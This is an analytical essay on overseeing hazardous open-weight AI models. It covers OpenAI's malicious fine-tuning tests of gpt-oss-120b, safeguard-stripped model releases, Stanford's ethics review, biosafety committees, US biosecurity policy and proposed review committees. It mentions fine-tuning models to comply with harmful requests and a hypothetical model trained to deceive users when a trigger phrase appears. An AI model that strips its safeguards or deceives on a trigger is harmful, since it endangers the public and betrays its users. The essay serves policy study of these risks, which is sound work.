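Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking.

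OpenAI released the original model, partly because of the test results, but kept the weights of the misused versions private. Wallace and colleagues described the training only in general terms, and judged that the value of being open about the tests outweighed the help this might give an attacker.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the misused versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI also asked three outside reviewers to comment on the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

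The outside review was useful but narrow. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an early draft of the research paper, but METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

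METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. METR's own table lists eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. The partly addressed one was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as highly capable. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. METR could therefore check how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but it couldn't check what level of danger would lead the company to withhold a model.

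OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it was judging its own product, but its misused models received more review than the ethics statements from Nevada, Granada and Oxford describe. A university could copy some of that review at little expense. The outside experts received a draft paper and non-public details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour.

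### Testing the "already public" argument

Several of these groups defended a release by pointing to what was already available, but they meant different things by "available". *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) released the weights of the small models it had used to study ways of getting past refusals, none larger than 1 billion weights. It argued that anyone with enough computing power could train such models from the same public data.

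| Source | What is already available | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Stripped versions of the same originals | He found versions of nine originals and tested those of five | Whether the versions of the other four work as well |
| *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | The ingredients for training similar models | The starting models and training data are public | How many people have the skill and computing power |
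| Wallace and colleagues | Other open-weight models with similar abilities | Test scores for three rival models | How the rivals would score after the same fine-tuning |

When the evidence is good, the argument shows that one more release adds little risk. A reviewer can check part of the claim by searching a model hub for a few minutes. But the argument doesn't show that the models are safe or give a reason to release them, so a group still needs a scientific one.

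OpenAI had the strongest evidence because it compared models' abilities rather than just listing alternatives. Wallace and colleagues found that their model, fine-tuned for misuse, was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but usually by a small margin. They did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, which would probably have raised those models' scores and narrowed the margin.

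A model's quality is harder to establish than its availability. Young claims only that comparable models exist, not that they are equally effective. Suppose the public version of a model still refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests and makes frequent mistakes, while a researcher's version refuses five and works as well as the original. Both would turn up in the same search, but the researcher's version would be more useful to someone with bad intentions. Published test results can also show such a person which version to choose, although defenders need the same results.

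The convenience of a ready-made stripped model matters most for people who couldn't remove a model's safeguards themselves. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked participants to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus by putting openly malicious questions to an original open-weight model and to a stripped version of it. The original usually refused, while the stripped version gave some participants nearly all the key information. The study shows that having the original is not the same as having a stripped version ready to use. It had no group that used only a search engine, however, so it doesn't show how much the stripped model added to what was already online.

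The argument also does not cover an original model if nobody has yet published a stripped version of it. Young recognised this with OLMo 2 32B, but he acknowledges that his automatic gate still let anyone have the weights. Anyone who releases a stripped version after him can now point to his models as already public.

Releasing the first stripped version of OLMo 2 32B probably did little harm. Stripped versions of newer models were already available, including one made from its own successor, and a person planning harm would have little reason to prefer the older model. The added risk should be judged against the best model such a person could otherwise get for the task, whatever it was made from. The first stripped version of the most capable open-weight model could therefore add a lot of risk, even if the first stripped version of an outdated model adds almost none.

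The baseline also changes as other developers release models, so the added risk of releasing a model can fall within weeks even if the model itself is no safer. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the tests, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded that the new models had caught up enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

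This is a sound way to judge a single release, but it can justify a long series of them. In SecureBio's tests, the misused gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average than the DeepSeek model when both could browse the web. If ten developers each released a model four points better than the last, the best public score would rise by 40 points, yet each developer could truthfully say that its own model added only a little. A fixed limit on dangerous capability would stop such a series, so it matters that OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds.

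## A field trial of ethics review tied to funding

Several of the groups that explained their release decisions named no outside reviewer, and they made those decisions after finishing the model. Stanford University has tried reviewing AI projects earlier, before researchers receive funding. Its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020 as a condition of grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A faculty panel considers how a project could harm people outside the study, which ordinary ethics boards mostly can't do. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the program's first year. They tied the review to grants because most AI research at Stanford never goes to an ethics board, but researchers are usually seeking funding.

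### From application to payment

Applicants add a statement of about a page to their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce each risk, and explain how their own design applies it. The ESR team added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

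HAI judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund to the panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one who knows the general field and one from a different discipline. The first panels drew on nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see the comments but not the rating, which the chairs use to pick proposals for the whole panel to discuss.

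The panel clears some proposals at this point and asks the other applicants to respond. Its first comments are anonymous, so panel members can criticise a colleague's project without damaging their relationship. A chair handles the correspondence from then on. Applicants reply in a written addendum, which can include commitments about how they will do the research. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

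ESR then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. If the panel and the applicants can't agree, HAI's leaders decide. ESR can therefore delay a grant and advise against it, but it can't refuse one. Margaret Levi, a political scientist who co-founded the review, said "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher" (Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021)).

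### The first 41 proposals

In its first year, ESR reviewed proposals for six large grants and 35 seed grants, which are smaller awards for early-stage work. The panel asked all six large teams and ten of the seed applicants to respond to its comments, and three of the ten went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one member was interested in vetoing several.

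Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in the 35 seed proposals by theme. These were the most common:

| Issue | Proposals where applicants raised it | Proposals where the panel added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the ethics board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
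| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The last column counts only issues that the applicants had not raised themselves. Dual use came up in about half of the proposals, and in eight of them the applicants hadn't mentioned it. Those eight are the best evidence that this kind of review could help with hazardous models, because outsiders noticed a possible misuse before the work began.

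The panel identified new risks in 26 of the 35 proposals, but Bernstein and colleagues recorded only six instances of specific advice on how to reduce a risk. One medical researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped with the hard part, which was working out how much each concern mattered.

One seed project planned AI models for remote sensing, the study of the Earth from a distance, usually by satellite. The applicants recognised that authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that the project added little risk because such states could already gather the data to train their own. Young made a similar argument for releasing his stripped models. The panel members pointed out that the applicants' argument relied on an assumption about what malicious users would prefer, and that naming a misuse does not prevent it. They then cleared the project without asking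 for a reply.

The panel pressed harder on a project to sense workers' stress, which employers could use to monitor staff. The researchers explained how they would protect the data but not what should happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features of their design, and why these matter, in every paper from the project. Anyone can check whether they kept that promise, but it doesn't bind a company that sells the technology.

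### What the researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 projects (66%) replied. Of the people who replied, 58% said that ESR had influenced the design of their research. Stanford University gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which fits 15 people out of 26, so a few projects apparently sent more than one reply. The overall share would be about 40% if ESR had influenced none of the 12 projects that didn't answer, and about 70% if it had influenced all of them.

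Everyone who replied was willing to submit a project to ESR again. Among those whose proposals the panel had cleared at once, 37% would do so only if a funder required it. All of those who had gone through the further exchange would do so voluntarily. This is encouraging because they had done most of the extra work, but they came from ten projects at most.

Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 of the projects give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Four named a concrete change they had made, and two of these described significant changes. Another six expected the review to shape projects that had barely started. Five reported no change, and one said the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

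Sarah Billington, a professor of civil engineering, led one project that did change. Her team was designing buildings that sense how their occupants are feeling and adjust to suit them. The panel worried that an employer could use the sensors to watch its staff, a possibility the team hadn't thought through. The team began to consider new ways to anonymize the data and expanded its research into what people want done with such data.

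The evaluation can't show how many of these changes ESR caused. HAI sent every seed project it wanted to fund through the review, so there was no control group. The team also didn't measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few applicants said they had chosen this grant programme because of the review. The interviewers sensibly came from outside the ESR and HAI faculty, but they told the researchers, whose work HAI might fund again, that it would receive a report.

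Stanford is also an unusual setting because it has its own money to give out and enough professors of ethics and social science to fill a panel. A smaller university may have neither. More importantly for hazardous models, the results all come from what researchers said about their plans. Nobody examined the models the projects later produced or checked who could get them. A researcher could truthfully say that ESR had improved the design and still post a dangerous model a year later.

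### Five years of operation

In November 2024, members of the ESR team wrote to NSF, which had asked for advice on research ethics. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that ESR had by then reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. That averages a little over 30 a year, fewer than the 41 reviewed in the first year. ESR had not yet had to work at a much larger scale, which David Magnus, a medical ethicist who helped found it, had called the biggest challenge because reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals is very different from reviewing 40 (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*).

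Over the five years, deliberate misuse came up in 61% of HAI projects, second only to bias at 80%. One team planned a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing its statement that someone could use the program to design poisons. The researchers promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool. When the panel encouraged them to do more, they consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to ESR for help.

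Magnus recalled in Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025) that researchers wanted help preventing misuse but "had no idea of what to do". ESR had no ready answer either. In November 2024, he and his colleagues published a framework for biomedical AI that suggests measures such as restricted access. The framework is an achievement of the review, but it also shows that a panel can spot a danger years before anyone can tell researchers how to handle it.

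The team mainly advised NSF to build on what it already does. NSF applicants must describe how their work could benefit society, and the team suggested having them describe possible harms in the same place. It also thought that adding one or two suitable reviewers to an existing panel might take less time than setting up a separate process. Adding reviewers differs from Stanford's own arrangement and would be easier for a large funder to afford.

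Another lesson transfers less well to hazardous models. The team found it more productive to consider a technology in the setting where people will use it than to judge it by itself. This led reviewers of a cancer diagnosis tool to ask whether insurers might use it to deny claims. A model that anyone can download has no particular setting, so a reviewer would have to start from what the model can do.

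ESR was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due that August, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page ESR statement. It lists ESR's recommendation as a selection criterion alongside intellectual merit. One engineer interviewed after the first year had worried about this kind of combination, with a project scored on both its science and its value to society.

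ESR coverage within HAI may be uneven. Stanford HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* asks for an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs. The call for letters of intent in Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant* doesn't mention the ESR, though full proposals have separate requirements. The Hoffman-Yee programme gives each winning team up to $500,000 in the first year of its grant. All six large grants in the ESR's first year came from this programme, and the panel sent all six back with questions.

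The founders hoped from the start that other universities would copy ESR, and they offer their materials for download. However, they name no university that has done so in their letter to NSF, although an example would have strengthened their case. The Stanford Daily reported that Stanford researchers outside the grant programme had asked ESR to look at their projects, and that the team had begun to expand beyond HAI. A likely obstacle elsewhere is that the design needs a funder willing to hold back its money and let outsiders comment on its choices.

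### A model organism under ESR

Suppose a Stanford professor applies for a seed grant to train a capable open-weight model to deceive its users whenever a certain phrase appears. Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which gives instructions for applicants, lists dual use among the common risks and tells researchers to think about what happens after the work leaves the lab. To complete the statement honestly, the professor would have to discuss who will get the model. The panel could ask whether a smaller model would do, and request a written commitment to keep the weights private. This would happen before the first training run, when the plan is still easy to change.

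The panel would need a member who understands model weights, because ESR's standard advice could mislead the applicant. The example remedy for dual use in ESR's instructions is to run a sensing program on the user's own device, so that no employer or government can collect the data. This protects well against surveillance, but doing the same with a deceptive model would mean giving every user a copy of it.

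Neither committee is clearly responsible for how model files are stored. Under the instructions, the ethics board handles risks that arise during the research, and ESR handles risks that arise afterwards. If someone stole a checkpoint halfway through the project, the theft would happen during the research, but it would endanger people outside the study, whom the ethics board doesn't protect. A panel member could still ask where the files will be kept, but the instructions don't prompt them to.

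ESR is also weak when the danger appears after the grant is awarded. A group might win a grant to test a safeguard and discover in the sixth month that its model is far more capable of harm than the proposal suggested. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for a brief update in each project's annual report. But a seed grant lasts only a year, so the update would arrive as the money ran out, perhaps after the group had posted the model. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but researchers don't have to report whether they kept their commitments to the panel. A worried group could go back to ESR voluntarily, as the chemical toxicity team did.

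The largest gap in the review is probably projects without a grant from a participating programme. Stanford's Alpaca cost so little that a similar project would hardly need a grant. Only faculty members can lead a project under the 2026 seed call, which leaves out a doctoral student who fine-tunes a model independently. A professor who disliked the panel's questions could also look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues cite this option in reply to the charge that ESR threatens academic freedom, but it also makes the review easy to avoid.

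## How biosafety committees work and what they leave out

A professor who disliked the questions from Stanford's panel could look for money elsewhere, but a biologist can't avoid a biosafety committee that way. If an American university receives NIH money for research with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different sources), NIH's safety guidelines apply to all such research there, whoever pays for it. The university's biosafety committee applies them. These committees have existed for 50 years, long enough to find out how they work in practice.

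### Origins in the 1970s

The NIH guidelines grew out of a warning from the scientists who had developed the gene-splicing technique. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) recounts how Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other Stanford researchers found a way to insert foreign DNA into bacteria. In 1974, a panel that Berg chaired warned in *Science* that some of the new molecules could be hazardous. Its members worried, for example, that bacteria engineered to resist antibiotics might escape. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss the risks, and in 1976 NIH issued the guidelines, which required the institutions it funded to set up biosafety committees.

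The scientists largely wanted to govern themselves. When Senator Edward Kennedy proposed giving oversight to an independent commission, major scientific organisations rallied to defeat his bill. The guidelines are therefore a condition of funding and don't have the force of law. NIH can demand changes and, at least in theory, withdraw its money. In 1976 David Clem, a councillor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected that NIH would be policing research it also funded and encouraged. Cambridge passed its own rules, but few other cities did.

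### From registration to inspection

A biosafety committee has at least five members, at least two of whom must come from outside the institution to represent the local community. The university registers the committee with NIH and reports changes every year, according to NIH (2026). Researchers submit their projects to the committee and generally can't start work until it approves them.

Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who chaired the biosafety committee at Virginia Tech, described the process to Undark. Each research plan was 50 to 100 pages long. He gave it to members who knew the subject, or to someone at another institution if none did. The committee then looked at the researcher's experience, the laboratory and the training to judge whether the group could do the experiment without endangering its workers or the neighbourhood.

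Undark's reporter watched three committees. At Columbia University, a community member asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study the SARS and MERS viruses could keep them from mingling. At NYU Langone Health, the committee discussed a laboratory's precautions for a strain of the COVID-19 virus adapted to infect mice. Both discussions were about preventing accidents, which specialists call biosafety. They use "biosecurity" for preventing theft and deliberate misuse, which are the main danger with most hazardous AI models.

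Some institutions with large research operations employ biological safety officers, who inspect laboratories and help researchers prepare for review. Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. They must report some exposures to dangerous organisms immediately.

### Hazards that universities added

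Many universities have given their committees more work than NIH requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) reports that many committees also review other experiments with biological materials and potentially hazardous agents, at their institutions' discretion. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a review article, most committees oversee other dangerous biological research, such as collecting and storing deadly pathogens. Natural pathogens can kill people without containing any recombinant DNA, so a committee limited to NIH's guidelines would miss an obvious danger.

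*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of American institutions, found that public and non-profit institutions were more likely than for-profit ones to review experiments beyond the scope of federal dual-use policy. The cities of Boston and Cambridge have filled another gap by requiring a committee wherever anyone does recombinant DNA research, even if the institution has no NIH funding.

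A university could use the same discretion to send hazardous AI models to its biosafety committee. However, the hazards universities have added so far have mostly been close to the committee's existing work. A member who knows how to contain an engineered virus can also judge a plan for storing a natural one, but that knowledge helps little in deciding whether a fine-tuned model gives a novice useful instructions or whether the permissions on a shared server are too loose.

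### How well the committees perform

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a group that monitored biological weapons research, asked 390 biosafety committees for their minutes. NIH required them to supply minutes on request, but many universities declined. Some did not seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, a centre for research on potential biological weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

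Surveys from the same period support his complaint. Undark reports that researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of those that replied did not train their members, and many approved research without the full committee, which also broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. Well-run committees were probably more likely to reply, so committees overall may have been worse than those that did.

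NIH sometimes stepped in. Soon after Adelman joined the Virginia Tech committee in 2007, the agency found that it wasn't working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Researchers there were used to what Adelman called "minimal review, rubber-stamping", and some senior colleagues resented being told that their work fell short. Adelman was seeking tenure at the time and needed the approval of senior colleagues. The experience still convinced him that a committee can be effective if it has a committed chair and strong support from the university.

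NIH does not audit committees to check that they work. Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that auditing "isn't really our role as a funder". Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long criticised the system, wants an independent federal agency to enforce binding rules. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, said weak programmes are rare in her experience because a university has too much to lose from an accident.

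Either view was still hard to check when Undark repeated Hammond's request on a small scale. It asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes, and six weeks later none had supplied any. Four eventually did, and after nearly five months a fifth said its minutes were ready. Access should be easier now, because NIH requires institutions to publicly post online the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025. Finding committees that never meet should no longer require sending 390 letters, as Hammond did.

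Minutes can show that a committee discussed a project, but not that the discussion prevented an accident. Showing that would require comparing accident rates under strong and weak committees, and weak committees may also be bad at reporting accidents. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) notes that separate reviews at each institution working on a joint project can add cost and delay without evidence of more safety. It describes an agreement that lets one committee review the project for all of them. The evidence that committees can exist only on paper is therefore better than the evidence that they make laboratories safer, which comes mostly from people like Adelman who have seen a bad committee improve.

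### NIH's draft of August 2026

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued on 19 August, proposes replacing the guidelines with a broader policy that covers laboratory research with any biohazard that could endanger human health. This includes toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that can cause brain disease), natural organisms that cause disease in people, and genetically modified cells and organisms. The draft would require much of what universities have added voluntarily. It would drop genetically modified plants, which the current guidelines cover.

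The policy would also apply more widely, covering all biohazard research, including privately funded work, at any institution that receives any NIH funding. A senior official would have to give NIH a written assurance that the institution complies, and NIH would have to approve that assurance at least every four years. Committees could approve a project for no more than three years, and researchers would need approval before making any change that might affect its safety.

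The draft would let one member or a small group approve lower-risk research for the whole committee. The current rules forbid this, and it resembles one of the violations the surveys found. Allowing it is sensible if it leaves the committee more time to review dangerous projects. The committee would still have to hear about every such approval.

The draft has two levels of incident reporting. Institutions would notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of them, and send a full report within 30 days. They would also have to post reports of serious and lesser incidents online. They could send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre. NIH could not use these reports for enforcement if nothing escaped into the environment and nobody caught an infection in the laboratory. This would encourage people to report mistakes they could otherwise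 hide.

Public comment closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH does not appear to have published a final version since. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so it can't apply before late April 2027.

The broader scope would still leave out AI models. The draft defines laboratory research as work inside biological containment facilities, which a fine-tuning run doesn't need. Its definition of novel organisms gives the example of an organism that scientists have made with AI's help, but the committee would review only the organism, not the model used to help design it.

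### The federal policy of July 2026

A separate federal policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), deals more directly with misuse. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. The policy also restricts some research abroad.

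Before applying for federal money, a lead researcher must attest in writing whether a life-sciences project meets the definition or has the potential to. A project has that potential if experts would expect a dangerous result with more than a trivial likelihood, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. If the project may qualify, the researcher works with a university review panel to analyse its risks and benefits. The panel has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest. The government encourages universities to include local residents and someone from the biosafety committee.

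If a federal agency wants to fund the project, the panel and the researcher prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable, and the agency decides. Once the work begins, the university panel checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. A researcher whose project unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

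The federal body may also randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. If it audited the full 25%, a researcher who signed one false attestation a year would have about a 58% chance of at least one audit in three years. The policy sets no minimum, so the real chance could be close to zero. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as the university's, so administrators have a strong reason to check what researchers sign.

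*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules were based on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. A list is easier to apply but misses new threats. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. For example, one passage requires a university panel only where federally funded work has dangerous potential, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-sciences money.

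The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the federal body and gives universities until 16 January 2027 to set up their panels. NIH has kept potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects paused until it issues its own requirements, so there is no record yet of how the new system performs.

### What the policy says about computer-only research

The July policy applies when researchers plan to make or modify a dangerous organism in the laboratory, even if a computer produced the design. But purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy" unless it involves an "entity of concern". This exemption expressly includes developing computational models and using them to design new biological agents. The exception for entities of concern covers research in countries the government considers a concern, and research outside the United States by institutions or people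 it considers a concern.

The policy can cover research that it doesn't prohibit. It counts bioinformatics (the use of computers to analyse biological data) as life-sciences research, and it requires universities that receive federal life-sciences money to evaluate all their life-sciences research against its definitions. A computational biologist seeking federal funds would therefore probably have to sign an attestation. The biologist could almost always attest that the work isn't dangerous gain-of-function research, because such research must involve a biological agent and a file of model weights doesn't count as one.

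In the Oxford experiment, Maiwald and colleagues restored a model's ability to handle viral proteins. If an American group did the same with federal money, it could truthfully attest that it was not working with a biological agent, so the policy would not require anyone to decide whether the group should post the model's weights. The ban could apply if the group worked with an institution on the government's list, even though the model would be no more dangerous.

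The policy it replaced, the U.S. Government's *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP* of May 2024, gave universities more guidance on such projects. It encouraged them to oversee computational research, whoever funded it, that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent or toxin. The university would weigh the risks and benefits, decide whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share results and datasets responsibly.

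The guidance was voluntary, so a university could have ignored it without penalty, and the Congressional Research Service described computational models as outside the 2024 policy's oversight. The guidance was also due to take effect only in May 2025, the same month an executive order called for the policy to be revised or replaced. Even so, it gave university officials something to cite when asking a research group about its model. The Oxford project might not have met the test, since predicting how a protein behaves is different from designing a pathogen, but someone would have had a reason to check whether it did.

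In place of that guidance, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy refers to AI's risks but doesn't call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects. Monitoring could lead to better rules later, but it gives universities no guidance now.

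A reasonable argument for leaving computational biology alone is that the government can act when a design becomes physical. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must check both the customer and the sequence. The policy places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

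This later check is useful but incomplete, because screening software can miss dangerous sequences, as the Microsoft team found with its redesigned toxins. Models that write malicious code or fraudulent messages have no equivalent of the DNA order, where such a check could take place, because their output can do damage as it is. A general-purpose model stripped of its safeguards would usually fall outside both the 2024 and 2026 policies, because removing refusals isn't life-sciences research.

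### Which features suit model weights

| Feature of biosafety oversight | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Funding condition for the whole university | Yes | Administrators fear losing grants whatever the hazard |
| Outside members | Yes | They have less stake in the university's research |
| Risk assessment based on the parent organism | Yes | A modified model keeps most of the original's abilities |
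| Approval before work starts | Partly | Unregistered projects are easier to hide |
| Incident reports | Partly | A warning helps, but nobody can clean up a leak |
| Public minutes | Partly | They can reveal where hazardous files are |
| Inspection | Partly | An inspector can check a server but can't find every copy |
| Physical containment | No | Copying is free and needs no laboratory |

The funding condition is the most valuable feature to copy because it would cover the cheap projects that a review tied to individual grants misses. A university-wide rule would apply to a doctoral student with a rented processor, although somebody would still have to know about the project. Even in biology, where other people can see a laboratory's equipment and supplies, nearly 30 institutions had no reliable way to ensure that experiments reached the committee.

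NIH's draft also has a good method for judging modified organisms. The reviewer starts with the risks of the parent organism and considers how each change affects them. If an organism combines genetic material from several sources, the reviewer initially assumes that each piece will work as it did in its original host. A reviewer of AI models could likewise start with the original model's abilities and assume that fine-tuning has preserved them until tests show otherwise.

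Advance approval works less well for AI research than for biology because training is so fast. Biologists can usually describe an experiment and wait for a committee to meet, but an AI group can fine-tune a model in hours and make dozens of versions for one paper. If every version needed separate approval, the committee would either stop the research or start approving forms unread. It could approve a range of planned changes at once, but might then miss a version that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

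The comparison with biosafety fails on containment because a model's weights are easier to copy than a virus. A thief who takes a virus sample can grow more, but needs equipment, skill and some tolerance for personal risk. Someone who copies weights needs a storage drive, and the group may not notice because the original file remains in place. A safety officer can confirm that a server is encrypted and read its access logs, but can't establish that a former student has no copy at home. Weights are safer than a virus in one respect, since a lost drive can't infect the person who finds it.

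Incident reports are still worth having. A biosafety committee can check that staff have cleaned the laboratory after a spill and treated anyone exposed, but a university can only try to limit further copying of leaked weights, so a report within 24 hours is much more useful than one within 30 days. Confidential reporting of near misses would suit AI research particularly well. A student who accidentally made a private model public for an hour might admit it if the university couldn't lose its grants because of the report.

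The largest omission is deliberate release. NIH's draft excludes it from the definition of laboratory research, so the committee's procedures are designed to keep the hazard inside the laboratory. AI researchers commonly post finished models for anyone to download, and a reviewer's most important decision is often whether to allow this. The university panels under the July policy are a closer precedent, because the plans they oversee can include cybersecurity, limits on transferring technology and control over what researchers publish. But every member the policy requires is an expert in the life sciences, and none has to understand AI.

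## Proposals for a university committee on hazardous models

A committee for hazardous AI models would need members who understand AI. Sara Jordan, a scholar of public administration at Virginia Tech, designed one in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019) because few of the many people calling for such committees had worked out how they would operate. Other designs have followed. German universities already have committees that could advise on a hazardous model. Since April 2026, China has required universities that do AI research to set up ethics committees for that research.

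### Jordan's review committee

Jordan compared ethics boards, animal research committees and biosafety committees, and chose the biosafety committee as the best template because it deals with the most uncertain science. Her proposed committee would have at least seven members, with collective expertise in AI design and programming. At least one member would come from outside the institution. As AI systems became more capable, another member would speak for them, much as vets speak for laboratory animals. The committee would have about as much power as a university's other review committees.

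The committee would judge risks to people, animals, the environment and national security, but not research methods or the general value of AI research. Before training started, researchers would describe to the committee the system they planned to build, its storage, security and network access, how they would share the results, and any dual use.

The committee's scrutiny of a project would depend on its risk group, one of four adapted from biosafety. Group 1 systems pose no threat to people's welfare or ability to make decisions, such as Jordan's example of game software that adapts to its players. Group 2 systems could do limited harm that people can prevent or correct, such as an autocorrect program that weakens its users' grammar. Group 3 covers significant harm, and group 4 covers irreparable harm. Researchers would only have to notify the committee of a group 1 project, but would need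 its approval to start one in group 2. Projects in groups 3 and 4 would generally also go to a new federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise.

The groups are a poor fit for hazardous models because they mostly measure what a system does to the people who use it or live with it. A model stripped of its safeguards mainly endangers people who have no contact with it. Jordan treats dual use separately, but her examples are surveillance tools and weapons, which she would prefer the federal committee to review.

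### Navaie's committee for information hazards

Navaie's code for alignment research starts from openness. Researchers publish their materials unless they can justify withholding them, and a "disclosure ladder" gives them four options:

| Level | What the group does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Publishes its code, data and results, as far as the law allows |
| L1 | Publishes them with dangerous prompts, weights or attack details removed |
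| L2 | Shares the sensitive material with vetted outsiders on agreed terms |
| L3 | Announces the restriction and its reasons now, and releases the material once the risk has fallen |

The ladder separates the evidence for a claim from the thing that could do harm. Navaie compares this with the practice of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side effects but not how they make the drug.

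A group that wants to withhold material convenes a committee of at least three people: the project's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. They sign a five-part record of who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of the ladder applies, and when the decision will be reconsidered. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then lists the committee members, the kind of material withheld, the level, and the date for reconsideration. If a research claim will be used to justify deploying an AI system, the code requires a standing committee that keeps minutes.

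Critics can challenge a restriction, its continuation past its set date, or the committee's independence. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half its members must have played no part in the original decision.

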